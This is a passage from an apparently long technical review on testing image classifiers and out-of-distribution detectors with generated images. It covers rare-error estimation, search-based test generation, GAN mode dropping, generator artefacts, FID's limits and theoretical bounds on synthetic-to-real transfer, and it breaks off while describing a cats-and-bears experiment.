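The rate of confident errors is easy to estimate from randomly generated images. If a developer generates 10,000 bags without searching for errors and the classifier confidently calls 300 of them ankle boots, the confident-error rate for generated bags is about 3%.

Rare errors take many draws to find, and measuring their rate takes even more. Khandait and colleagues put the expected number of draws before the first failure at about one divided by the failure's probability, which is a million for the rare bag. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SCARCE* that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% requires about 10 million classifications.

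*Subset simulation* searches for failures while keeping track of how often they occur. The program draws 20,000 inputs at random and keeps the 10% closest to failure. Short Markov chains then produce 20,000 new inputs, all at least as close to failure as the furthest of those kept, and the program again keeps the closest 10%. Each round multiplies the probability by 0.1, so five rounds reach events with a probability of 1 in 100,000, using about 100,000 inputs instead of the 10 million needed for random sampling.

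The method needs a measure of closeness to failure. Wang and colleagues learn one from labelled examples of failures and normal cases. They tested their version on altered handwritten digits, where they could check the answer against a very large random sample. Its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of the traditional version, which systematically overcounted failures. For an extrapolation probe, the classifier's confidence in "ankle boot" would be an obvious measure of closeness. The method could still miss an isolated pocket of boot-like bags if none of the first 20,000 pictures were near it.

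Any rate obtained this way describes the generator's output. A GAN may produce images of clutch bags more or less often than people carry them, and the developer's settings also change the mix. One common setting, *truncation*, pulls each latent code towards the average code, which makes the pictures cleaner but less varied. Wrong proportions can badly distort a rate, but a search for errors can still succeed because it only needs some way to generate a bag that causes one. Khandait and colleagues count it as an advantage of their method that the generator need not be a faithful model of the system under test.

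### The same classifier under different searches

Newer search tools often report the share of attempts that ended in an error. This share has the same problem as a mean confidence, although it looks more like an error rate. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) compared three tools on familiar categories. Mimicry mixes the latent codes of a GAN, and GIFTbench mutates and recombines those of a diffusion model. HyNeA, the paper's own tool, attaches a small trainable network to a diffusion model. It adjusts that network separately for each picture until the classifier changes its answer, while keeping the picture close to the original.

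| Classifier under test | Mimicry | GIFTbench | HyNeA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EfficientNetV2-M (ImageNet) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ViT-L-16 (ImageNet) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50 (attributes of faces) | 0.01 | 0.47 | 1.00 |

The face classifier, which recognises attributes such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses", failed on 1%, 47% or 100% of attempts depending on the tool. Weissl and colleagues attribute the 1% to Mimicry's method of steering a picture towards a rival category, since "smiling" has no clear rival. A developer who had only Mimicry could easily have concluded that this classifier was nearly faultless, so a search that finds few errors is weak evidence that errors are rare.

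HyNeA has the opposite problem on ImageNet, where it made all three classifiers fail every time and so couldn't rank them. It needed an average of about 25 classifier queries for the first two and 17 for the third, which gives a little more information about how they differ. But the number of queries varied enormously between images, and it also depends on the tool.

Some of the counted errors may not have been errors, because altering a picture can change what it shows. When people looked at a sample of the altered ImageNet pictures, they still saw the original object in 79% of those from HyNeA, 46% of those from GIFTbench and 29% of those from Mimicry.

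The settings of a single tool can matter almost as much. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) used a GAN to look for errors by one Fashion-MNIST classifier, again on familiar categories, and had people check the pictures. They needed 718 starting codes to collect 25 valid errors with one truncation setting, but only 93 with a simpler search that tightened truncation step by step. The "fault rate" rose from 3.5% to 27% for the same classifier.

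*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models: "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability".

### Searching for a detector's worst case

*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough search-based study of unfamiliar images. Its method, Evaluation-via-Generation, targets out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors rather than a classifier's labels. The familiar images are from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and the unfamiliar ones are house numbers (the SVHN dataset) or faces.

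Yoon and colleagues trained a StyleGAN2, a strong type of GAN, on the unfamiliar test pictures. They then searched its 64-number latent codes for pictures that a detector would accept as familiar. They weighted each code by e^(−score), where the score is the detector's measure of how unusual the picture looks. They ran 5,000 Markov chains of 2,000 steps each and kept the most familiar-looking picture from each chain. An appendix describes keeping the last picture instead, which would make the test milder. For comparison, they ran similar searches that only moved and distorted real pictures, or only changed their colours.

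The table gives the AUROC on house numbers for three detectors. CSI measures distances between features that a network learned without labels. Outlier Exposure is a classifier trained to give low confidence on a large extra collection of images. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far a picture's features lie from those of the known categories.

| Detector | Real pictures | Worst distortion | Worst colours | Worst GAN picture |
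|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.997 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |

An AUROC of 0.169 means that the detector scored a picture from the search as *more* familiar than a real familiar picture about 83% of the time. AUROC usually compares a random unfamiliar picture with a random familiar one, but in the last column the unfamiliar picture is the worst that a chain found in 2,000 steps.

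That kind of selection has a large effect even when pictures are drawn at random. Suppose one generated picture in 1,000 fools a detector. If someone draws 2,000 pictures at random and keeps the one the detector rates most familiar, the chance that it fools the detector is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The steps in a chain are not independent draws, so this figure doesn't apply directly to the experiment, but it shows how selection can make a rare error look common.

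### The missing control

The first column uses camera pictures, while the last uses GAN pictures picked by a search. Scores for random GAN pictures would help to separate the effect of the GAN from that of the search. If Outlier Exposure had an AUROC of 0.99 on random GAN house numbers, the search would account for nearly all of the fall to 0.620. If it had 0.65, the detector would often score the GAN's pictures like those of known categories even without a search, and the result would be little evidence about real house numbers.

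Yoon and colleagues show some random GAN pictures and call them almost indistinguishable from real ones, but unfortunately they don't report how the detectors scored them. Every chain starts from a random code, so the experiment must have produced thousands of these scores while searching for the worst cases.

Yoon and colleagues' searches over distortions and colours used no GAN, yet they still lowered the scores. Changing colour alone lowered the Mahalanobis detector's score to 0.484. They also tested each detector on the pictures that had fooled the others. CSI detected the pictures that the search had found for Outlier Exposure, and Outlier Exposure detected those found for CSI. All of these pictures came from the same GAN, so if it left a trace that made everything look familiar to either detector, that detector should have missed them. For these two detectors, the search is probably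 the main cause of the lower scores.

The Mahalanobis detector is harder to judge, because pictures found for other detectors fooled it too. The cause could be a trace the GAN leaves in its pictures, or the detector could be weak in general. Its score of 0.993 was also inflated, because Yoon and colleagues had tuned the detector on 1,000 real house numbers, which they acknowledge is not normally acceptable.

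The search sometimes drove the GAN to produce noise-like images, which it doesn't do when sampled in the ordinary way. Yoon and colleagues found no way to prevent this and kept the images, reasoning that noise is clearly not a familiar category either. That is fair for a test of whether a detector rejects unfamiliar inputs in general, but less fair for a test on house numbers. Even a random-draw control would not reveal this problem, so someone would have to look at the images the search selected.

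### What worst-case search is good for

Seven of the detectors had an AUROC between 0.989 and 0.998 on the real house numbers, so the fixed test set gave almost no reason to prefer one over another. Under the GAN search, their AUROCs ranged from 0.169 to 0.893. Whatever caused this spread, the seven detectors are clearly not equally robust.

The search also suggests possible weaknesses that a developer can test on photographs. The Mahalanobis detector tended to accept images with a pink or cyan tint. SSD, which like CSI uses features learned without labels, repeatedly accepted faces of blond white women. Yoon and colleagues came close to testing the tint on photographs when they recoloured real faces, which lowered the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC from 0.796 to 0.064.

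Some evidence suggests that the search finds real weaknesses. Earlier research had shown that three older detectors accept blurry pictures and pictures of nearly uniform colour. When Yoon and colleagues ran the search on these detectors, it returned pictures of that kind.

Their other measure, *MinRank*, suits this purpose better than AUROC because it describes only the single worst picture. It counts how many of 10,000 familiar test pictures the detector scores as more familiar than that one. For CSI, the count was 8,208 for the worst real house number and 6,866 for the worst generated one. For a detector called SNGP, the counts were 2,427 and 0, so SNGP scored at least one generated house number as more familiar than all 10,000 test pictures.

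The search did not always find a worse failure than the test set contained. On faces, SNGP's worst real picture had a MinRank of 8 (lower is worse), while the search reached only 13 on average, after 1,000 chains of 2,000 steps. Either the GAN could not generate a face that bad, or the search missed it. A reported "worst case" is therefore only the worst that a particular search found, and Yoon and colleagues warn that even a perfect result would not guarantee that a detector catches every outlier.

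### Failures that don't transfer

Images that fool one detector often don't fool a different kind. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, failures transferred most easily between detectors with similar designs. Outlier Exposure and three other classifiers that use softmax confidence as their score tended to be fooled by the same images, as did CSI and SSD. Failures transferred poorly between dissimilar strong detectors, such as Outlier Exposure and CSI.

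Generated bags that fooled last year's classifier are therefore a weak test of a replacement with a new design. Even if the new classifier handles all of them correctly, it may fail on different pictures, so the developer would have to run the search again. This also makes it awkward to compare classifiers using a search, because each is tested on pictures chosen to fool it, and the result depends partly on how well the search worked against that design. If every classifier is instead tested on the same random draws, a lower error rate means fewer errors on that set.

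Poor transfer could help with protection, since a system that ran Outlier Exposure and CSI together would catch many of the pictures that fool only one of them. But a search could also look for pictures that fool both, and Yoon and colleagues don't report testing this.

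## How do generated images of novel objects differ from real ones?

It would be hard to turn a search's results into an error rate even with a perfect generator. Actual generators also reproduce only part of the variety of real objects, leave traces of the generation process in their images, and sometimes fail to show the intended object. Any of these problems can lead a probe to find confident errors that real tandems wouldn't cause, or to miss ones that they would.

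### Missing variety

A generator *drops a mode* when it leaves out a whole kind of picture that its training data contained. A likely reason, described in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018), is that GAN training tends to penalise implausible pictures heavily and omissions only mildly. A GAN trained on bags can therefore do well by producing convincing handbags and no clutch bags.

In *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions*, Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry (2018) tested whether five early GANs produce different kinds of picture in the same proportions as their training data. They trained each GAN on equal numbers of several kinds, then used a classifier to count how many of each it produced. Every GAN favoured some kinds over others. In the test with five kinds of scene, a few kinds nearly disappeared from the generated pictures.

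They also looked for a subtler loss, *boundary distortion*, in which a GAN draws a category but leaves out the unusual examples at its edges. They trained one GAN on smiling faces and another on unsmiling ones, trained a classifier on images from both, and tested it on real photographs. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Pictures used to train the classifier | Accuracy on real faces |
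|---|---|
| About 156,000 real | 92.4% |
| About 150 real | 71.2% |
| About 156,000 from GANs | 55.8% to 65.3%, depending on the GAN |

A classifier trained on real photographs assigned the intended label to at least 93% of the GAN faces, so most of them were recognisable. Santurkar and colleagues therefore blame a lack of variety. I expect this is only part of the explanation, because each expression came from a different GAN, and a network could learn to tell the two GANs apart instead of learning what a smile looks like. A simple linear classifier did much better, scoring 83.4% with the best GAN's faces and 85.6% with real ones. Using ten times as many GAN faces raised its score only to 83.5%.

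Unusual members of a category matter to a probe because the classifier is most likely to confuse them with a category it knows. For example, it is most likely to label a bag "ankle boot" with high confidence when the bag is shaped like a boot.

Objects can also be missing from within a generated picture. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used a network that labels every pixel to compare the objects in 10,000 generated scenes with those in 10,000 real ones. A GAN trained on photographs of churches drew too few people, cars and fences. The researchers then started with real photographs that contained these objects and looked for the closest picture that the GAN's later layers could produce. The people were absent from these reconstructions, rather than blurred or distorted, and the rest of the scene looked normal, so someone checking the pictures by eye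 would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

An omission like this could make a probe undercount or overcount the classifier's errors. If a generator draws a tandem without riders, the image lacks some of the features that suggest "cyclist", and the probe may miss an error that real tandems cause. If the generator leaves out the second saddle and the second rider, the image shows an ordinary bicycle with one rider, and the probe counts the correct answer "cyclist" as an error.

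How much a GAN leaves out varies a lot between categories. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) trained an ImageNet classifier entirely on pictures from BigGAN-deep, one of the best GANs of the time. It was 43% accurate on real photographs, compared with 73% for a classifier trained on real photographs. For six categories, including red fox and strawberry, accuracy was slightly higher than with real training photographs, but for balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas it was 0%. A developer who finds that a GAN draws tandems well therefore can't assume that it draws mobility scooters well.

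These results are now mostly out of date. Generators were already improving rapidly in 2019, when Bau and colleagues summarised the mismatch between the objects in generated and real bedrooms as a single distance. The distance was 428.4 for an older GAN (WGAN-GP), 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, though StyleGAN still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, say that mode collapse, the extreme form of mode dropping, largely seems to be solved. They found a different problem in StyleGAN-XL, a much stronger successor. They searched for the latent code that would best reproduce a given picture. The search recovered almost exact copies of pictures the GAN had generated, which shows that the method works. When they tried it on the GAN's training photographs of birds, it returned realistic pictures of different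 birds, with about ten times the error. They conclude that GANs misrepresent almost every part of their training data.

A probe needs only a picture that the classifier treats in the same way as a real tandem, not an exact copy of one, so this result is less damaging for probes than it sounds. But it does mean that we can't assume a GAN can produce the tandems in its training photographs. Developers also can't check which objects a GAN can produce by measuring how closely it can reproduce a photograph. A GAN trained only on herons reproduced many photographs of sports cars about as closely as photographs of herons, by copying the background and leaving out the car.

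Text-to-image models have changed probes more than better GANs have. A model trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures can draw a tandem from a prompt, so the developer no longer needs enough photographs of tandems to train a GAN. Much of the variety now depends on the prompts. In *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) combined a subtype, a scene, a viewpoint, a lighting condition and an action in each prompt, which gave over 100,000 possibilities per category. They used three recent models to draw the ten categories of CIFAR-10, but only about 26% of the real CIFAR-10 pictures fell within the range of features covered by the generated ones. They attribute this to the smoother textures of generated pictures, so the figure doesn't measure only missing objects or poses.

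### Traces of the generator

Besides smooth texture, generated images can have finer traces, such as faint repeating patterns that a viewer would overlook. Khan and colleagues describe earlier research showing that GANs leave such patterns, and that detectors trained to spot GAN images fail on images from diffusion models, and vice versa.

Khan and colleagues found that generated pictures still carry strong traces of the generator. They trained 17 networks to separate their generated pictures from real CIFAR-10 photographs, and the networks' accuracy ranged from 97.3% to 99.9%. On pictures from a generator that wasn't used in training, accuracy fell to between 79.2% and 96.1%, because the networks classified more generated pictures as real. Some traces therefore seem to be common to several generators and others specific to one. Part of the difference between generated and real pictures may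 also come from resizing, since Khan and colleagues generated the pictures at 512 by 512 pixels and shrank them to 32 by 32.

A trace that a network can detect is a problem for a probe only if it changes the answers of the classifier being tested. The GenSyn10 results are somewhat reassuring. Khan and colleagues took 17 classifiers trained on photographs of the ten categories and tested them on the generated pictures without further training. The best scored 96.86%, compared with 98.83% on real photographs. Every classifier lost accuracy, by between 1.8 and 9.1 percentage points.

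They then trained the classifiers further on generated pictures and retested them on photographs. One vision transformer (a newer type of network) stayed about 95% accurate, but a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 52.0%. The ResNet-50 had apparently come to rely on features of the generated pictures that don't help it classify photographs. So a test that uses generated pictures may give realistic results for one classifier but not for another with a different design.

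High accuracy also doesn't show that confidence stays the same. If a trace halved all of the tandem's scores, the label would still be "cyclist", but a count of answers above 0.9 would no longer include it.

Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, measured the effect on confidence. Their benchmark, BROAD, treats generated images as a separate type of unusual input, alongside new categories, corrupted pictures and others. They generated 25 pictures for each ImageNet label with BigGAN and another 25 with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, all meant to show *known* categories. An AUROC below 0.5 means the classifier tends to be more confident about the generated pictures than about real ones.

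| | Real photographs | BigGAN | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, accuracy | 74.2% | 88.6% | 47.4% |
| ResNet-50, AUROC using confidence | – | 0.414 | 0.698 |
| Vision transformer, accuracy | 85.3% | 86.3% | 55.8% |
| Vision transformer, AUROC using confidence | – | 0.548 | 0.747 |

With ResNet-50, 12 of the 17 existing detection scores tested had an AUROC below 0.5 on the BigGAN images, while 16 of the 17 were above 0.5 on the Stable Diffusion images. If the same pattern holds for unseen categories, testing with BigGAN would exaggerate this classifier's confident errors and testing with Stable Diffusion would understate them.

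Traces may not be the only cause. BigGAN was trained on the same photographs as the classifier and may generate mostly typical examples, which are easy to label. Stable Diffusion may generate the wrong object, such as the machine when the label "crane" means the bird. But GradNorm, a score based on the classifier's gradients, separated BigGAN images from real photographs with an AUROC of 0.757, so the two do differ in some way that the classifier's confidence doesn't reflect.

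The confidence of the same ResNet-50 separated real photographs of unseen species from those of familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.883. Compared with that, the 0.698 for Stable Diffusion is a sizeable effect, and it appeared without any new category. If a classifier is unsure about a generated tandem, the reason may therefore be that the image is generated, rather than that tandems are new to the classifier. A developer can roughly estimate the generator's effect by also generating ordinary bicycles and comparing the classifier's confidence on those with its confidence on photographs of bicycles.

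### Pictures that don't show the intended object

Khan and colleagues found that one generator sometimes produced images of bulls when prompted for bullfrogs. They corrected this by adding scientific names to the prompts. A person would notice the mistake immediately, but an automated probe would count any confident label for the bull as a result about bullfrogs.

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, software-testing researchers Riccio and Tonella (2022) studied how often programs that search for a classifier's errors produce invalid pictures. They ran five tools that alter or generate pictures until the classifier gives the wrong label. From each tool, they collected 100 error-causing pictures for each of two digit datasets and 20 for ImageNet, where the intended object was always a pizza. They recruited 220 people online, had two of them judge whether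 each picture was valid, and discarded the pictures on which the two disagreed.

A picture counts as valid in this study if people can assign it any label from the classifier's list, so every good picture of a tandem, which isn't on the list, would be invalid. An extrapolation probe needs people to recognise the object that the generator was supposed to draw. That is closer to the study's second measure, the share of valid pictures that kept their original label. The two measures can differ widely. On house numbers, 90% of the pictures from Sinvad, a tool that searches a generator's latent codes, were valid, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. About 8% of all the pictures were therefore both valid and true classifier errors. In the other valid pictures the digit had changed, so the classifier's answer may well have been right.

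Sinvad had a different problem on ImageNet, where it used BigGAN. The assessors agreed on only 10 of its 20 images, and judged 4 of those 10 invalid. They judged all 20 pizza images from Feature Perturbations, another tool that used BigGAN, to be valid. The numbers are small, but the difference suggests that validity depends on how a tool searches as well as on its generator.

Software can't yet replace people in checking generated pictures. Riccio and Tonella tried two automated validators, which flag a picture if a network trained on the original data reconstructs it poorly. The validators accepted 84% of all the generated pictures and agreed with people 78% of the time. On ImageNet they accepted every picture, including the four that people had rejected. Riccio and Tonella think this is because a network trained on such varied photographs learns enough low-level detail to reconstruct almost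 anything, even an incoherent patchwork.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared types of generator using the same search method for each. They started from 100 latent codes per generator, discarded those whose pictures the classifier already got wrong, and repeatedly mutated and recombined the rest until the classifier's label changed. Two people, from a total of 364, assessed each picture. The table shows results for the larger of two mutation sizes. The last column combines the study's two measures, because a probe needs pictures that pass both.

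| Pictures | Generator | Error-causing pictures | Valid | Valid and still the original category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | GAN | 96 | 70% | 44% |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 40% | 14% |
| House numbers | GAN | 83 | 36% | 18% |
| | Diffusion | 95 | 23% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 32% | 7% |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 62% | 43% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | GAN | 85 | 84% | 27% |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 94% | 53% |
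| ImageNet, pizza | GAN | 99 | 87% | 44% |
| | Diffusion | 73 | 100% | 86% |

The diffusion model was clearly better than the GAN on photographs of objects, which most probes would need. It did worse on digits, possibly because it was first trained on very different colour pictures. Maryam and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, and current models would probably do better. But even on teddy bears, nearly half of the diffusion model's "errors" were not clear cases of the classifier mislabelling a teddy bear.

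People rated only the pictures that had caused an error, so we can't separate the effect of the search from the ordinary quality of the generator. If only a third of the GAN's random CIFAR-10 pictures are recognisable, the search didn't make the pictures harder to recognise, though there are good reasons to expect that it did.

The search picks whatever lowers its score, which is the confidence in the correct label minus the highest confidence in any other label. The score doesn't measure whether the picture is still recognisable, so distorting a teddy bear until it no longer looks like one lowers the score just as well as finding a real weakness in the classifier. Bayes-TrEx's formula has no term for recognisability either, only a prior, which a gain in confidence can outweigh.

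Searching for errors makes this worse, even if malformed pictures are rare. Suppose 1% of a generator's bags are malformed, and the classifier confidently calls 20% of the malformed bags ankle boots, but only 0.1% of the others. Out of 100,000 bags, it would misclassify 200 malformed ones and 99 well-formed ones, so two thirds of the errors that a search could find would come from 1% of the pictures. Many search tools, including the one that Maryam and colleagues used, also stop at the first error from each starting point, so a malformed bag can end a search that might otherwise have found a real weakness.

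Text-to-image models add another risk to extrapolation probes. Booth and colleagues' GAN was not trained on boots, so it was unlikely to draw one by accident, but a general-purpose model can draw both bags and boots. If a program searches that model's latent codes for a "bag" that the classifier confidently labels "ankle boot", the easiest solution may be a picture of a boot. The prompt should discourage this, but the bullfrog example shows that prompts can fail, so someone still has to check the pictures.

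### Why a low FID doesn't settle the matter

A developer might hope that a low Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) rules out these problems. If the Inception network produced only one feature per picture, FID would be:

FID = (average for real − average for generated)² + (spread of real − spread of generated)²

Here "spread" is the standard deviation. With Inception's many features, the formula uses only their averages, their spreads and how pairs of them vary together.

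*The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) gives an example of a difference that FID misses. In real pictures, a feature follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the generator spreads it evenly between −1.73 and 1.73. The averages and standard deviations match, so the FID is zero. But about 8% of the real pictures, which could be the boot-shaped bags, lie outside that range, and the generator produces none like them.

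FID can detect large omissions. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) replaced more and more of the digits 1 to 9 in a generated set with zeros, and the FID rose. But a rare style of bag has almost no effect on the average or spread of a large set, so FID can't show whether that style is missing.

Even for common objects, FID can be a poor guide to whether generated pictures can replace real ones. The table shows results from Ravuri and Vinyals, who trained a separate classifier on each set of pictures and tested it on real photographs. VQ-VAE-2 is a different type of generator that can also make close copies of existing photographs. A higher truncation value here means more varied pictures.

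| Training pictures | FID (lower is closer) | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 2.47 | 73.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 7.42 | 39.1% |
| VQ-VAE-2, copies of real photographs | 8.69 | 69.9% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 11.78 | 42.7% |
| VQ-VAE-2, new pictures | 38.05 | 54.8% |

The first BigGAN set is closer to real photographs, as measured by FID, than near-identical copies of those photographs are, but a classifier trained on the BigGAN images is far less accurate than one trained on the copies. Across BigGAN's truncation settings, the correlation between FID and accuracy was only 0.16.

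FID is no better at ruling out traces. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) says that training for recognition makes a network like Inception ignore differences in texture and sharpness, where many traces would be. According to *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), many recent generators report an FID of about 1.5 or less, which is better than the 1.68 that ImageNet's own validation photographs get against its training photographs. The same generators still score substantially worse than real photographs when the features come from other networks.

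A poor FID is hard to interpret too. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes that details such as JPEG compression and the resizing method can change the score, and that degrading the pictures sometimes improves the score. Khan and colleagues' pictures had an FID of 35.17, which looks bad, yet the best classifier labelled nearly 97% of them correctly.

As for malformed pictures, *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) describes cases in which individual pictures get better while FID gets worse. This happens, for example, when a diffusion model follows its prompt more strictly, which Maryam and colleagues say can reduce variety. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that FID underrates faces generated by diffusion models, compared with human judgement. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) finds that the link between FID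 and picture quality depends on which real pictures are used as the reference.

A better formula might fix some of these faults. But a generator that draws one malformed bag in 10,000 would still deserve an excellent score, and a search for the classifier's confident errors could return that bag.

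## Can a result on generated images be guaranteed to hold for real ones?

FID compares only averages and spreads, but even a better measure of distance would not necessarily settle whether generated pictures can stand in for real ones. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) proved in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* that two sets of pictures can be as close as you like by one standard measure while a classifier is almost perfect on one set and almost always wrong on the other. A test result on generated tandems might therefore not hold for real tandems, even if the two sets were extremely close by that measure.

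One analysis covers classifiers that choose between two labels, learn from generated pictures and then label real ones. It assumes that a picture has the same correct label whether it came from a camera or a generator. The outcome depends on whether the generator could have produced all, some or none of the real pictures.

### When the generator covers the real pictures

A generator *covers* the real pictures if it can produce every kind of picture that cameras produce. It may still produce some kinds very rarely, so the *density ratio* matters too. This is a kind's share of real pictures divided by its share of generated ones. If clutch bags make up 10% of real bags and 0.5% of generated ones, their density ratio is 20.

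Odunlami and colleagues prove that if the density ratio never exceeds some limit C, learning from generated pictures works at the same rate as learning from real ones, apart from a constant factor. If the network can represent the correct rule, their bound on the excess error (the error beyond that of the best possible classifier) shrinks with the fourth root of the number of training pictures. The density ratio multiplies this bound by √C, so with C at 20, a developer would need 400 times as many pictures to get the same bound. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) similarly concludes that learning remains feasible when the ratio is finite but can easily take orders of magnitude more data.

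Testing is simpler, because the classifier no longer changes. There is some set of pictures to which it gives a confident known label, and under full coverage that set can be at most C times as common among real tandems as among generated ones. If the generator can't produce some real tandems, all of those might belong to the set as well. So:

real confident-error rate ≤ C × generated confident-error rate + share of real tandems that the generator can't produce

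If C is 20, the generated rate is 0.1% and 5% of real tandems are missing, the real rate could be as high as 7%. Finding no confident errors in 10,000 random draws would lower that limit only to 5.6%, because the generated rate could still plausibly be 0.03%.

The developer knows neither C nor the missing share. Odunlami and colleagues think GANs and variational autoencoders probably fail to cover real pictures at all, because they turn a short latent code into a picture with many more pixels than the code has numbers. The GAN that drew bags for Bayes-TrEx could vary its pictures in only five ways, while a real picture has 784 pixels. Its possible outputs are like a sheet of paper in a room, and it can produce a real picture only if that picture lies exactly on the sheet.

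If a diffusion model has only a tiny chance of producing some common kind of tandem, C is enormous and the formula allows any error rate up to 100%. This is true even though diffusion models may have some chance of producing any picture, and so might cover everything.

### Right on every generated picture, wrong on every real one

Suppose a single number describes each picture of a shoe, namely how far the shoe reaches up the leg on a scale from 0 to 1. Below 0.5 it is a sandal, and from 0.5 upwards it is a boot. Real pictures happen to have the values 0.00, 0.02, 0.04 and so on, and generated ones 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on. Now take a classifier that gives the correct answer at the odd hundredths and the opposite answer at the even ones:

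| Value | Source | Correct label | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | Generated | Sandal | Sandal |
| 0.48 | Real | Sandal | Boot |
| 0.49 | Generated | Sandal | Sandal |
| 0.50 | Real | Boot | Sandal |
| 0.51 | Generated | Boot | Boot |
| 0.52 | Real | Boot | Sandal |

Its error is 0% on generated pictures and 100% on real ones, although every generated picture has a real neighbour only 0.01 away.

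The *Wasserstein distance* between two sets is the smallest average distance that the members of one set must move to turn it into the other. Here it is 0.01. If the values were a millionth apart, the distance would be a millionth and the errors would still be 0% and 100%. FID is the square of a distance of this kind, computed between bell curves fitted to the features, so a low FID doesn't guarantee similar error rates either.

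Odunlami and colleagues prove a general version, which divides real pictures into those the generator covers and those it misses. A flexible enough family of classifiers contains one whose error is within ε of the best possible on generated pictures and within ε of the worst possible on the missed real ones. The number ε is small and depends on how closely the family can approximate that combination. If the generator misses 5% of real pictures, this failure is limited to that 5%. If it misses all of them, the classifier can be wrong on almost all real pictures.

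Generating more images doesn't help, no matter how many, because any test based only on answers to generated images gives the same result for this classifier as for an ideal one.

The theorem doesn't imply that training will find such a classifier. The classifier that training produces depends on the architecture, the starting values and the training method, and these may well favour sensible behaviour.

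### Limiting how fast the answer can change

The bad classifier has to reverse its answer every hundredth of a unit. A *Lipschitz condition* rules this out by limiting how much the classifier's score can change per unit of distance.

Suppose a positive score means "boot", a negative one means "sandal", and a generated boot at 0.71 gets a score of 2. If the score can change by at most 100 per unit of distance, it must stay positive within 0.02 of the generated boot, so the real boots at 0.70 and 0.72 also get the right label. If the limit is 1,000 per unit, the score is only guaranteed to stay positive within 0.002, and the real boots could get either label.

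A smooth classifier can still fail if the correct label changes between neighbouring points. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which training and test points alternate along a line, with every training point labelled 0 and every test point labelled 1. A classifier that always answers 0 is as smooth as possible, yet it gets every training point right and every test point wrong. They add that the outcome would be the same if the points missing from training each had a very small probability of appearing there, so nominal coverage offers little protection.

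Odunlami and colleagues therefore restrict where the classifier's label and the correct label can change. They draw a ball around each generated picture that the classifier labels correctly, and neither label can change within that ball. The classifier's excess error on real pictures is then at most the share of real pictures outside all of the balls. This works even if the generator never produces a real picture, provided its pictures are close enough to real ones.

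Wasserstein distance also becomes useful again. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) shows that if a fixed classifier meets a Lipschitz condition, its average loss on two sets can differ by at most a constant times the distance between them. *Beyond Real Data* (Shidani, Farghly and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of condition to work out how much generated data to mix into a training set.

For a probe, this would limit the difference in *average* confidence between real and generated tandems, but not the difference in confident-error rate. Suppose the averages can differ by at most 0.001. If every generated tandem scored 0.8995 and every real one 0.9005, a threshold of 0.9 would give an error rate of 0% for the generated tandems and 100% for the real ones. A developer could allow for this by using a lower threshold for the generated pictures, such as 0.85. At most 2% of real tandems (0.001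 ÷ 0.05) could then score above 0.9 while their generated partners scored below 0.85.

I doubt many image classifiers could meet the condition with a useful limit. Hein and colleagues' search around noise pictures showed that an ordinary network's confidence can change a lot over a short distance, and distances between pictures are usually large. Two photographs of the same tandem from slightly different angles differ in most of their pixels, and a generated tandem will rarely match a real one more closely. Developers can force a network's output to change slowly, but Odunlami and colleagues note that this also makes the network worse at fitting the correct rule.

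### Cats, bears and four generators

Odunlami and colleagues first tested the theory on simple shapes, where they could gradually shift the generated data away from the real data. At one point, the best training runs had the lowest possible error on real data while the worst did no better than guessing. They conclude that a developer cannot tell from success on generated data which outcome they will get.

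The realistic test started with 10,400 ImageNet photographs, 1,300 for each of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A vision-language model captioned each photograph, and the captions served as prompts for four recent image generators. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each made one picture per caption. HunyuanImage 3.0 was slower, so it made only 1,000. The four generators produced 32,200 pictures in total.

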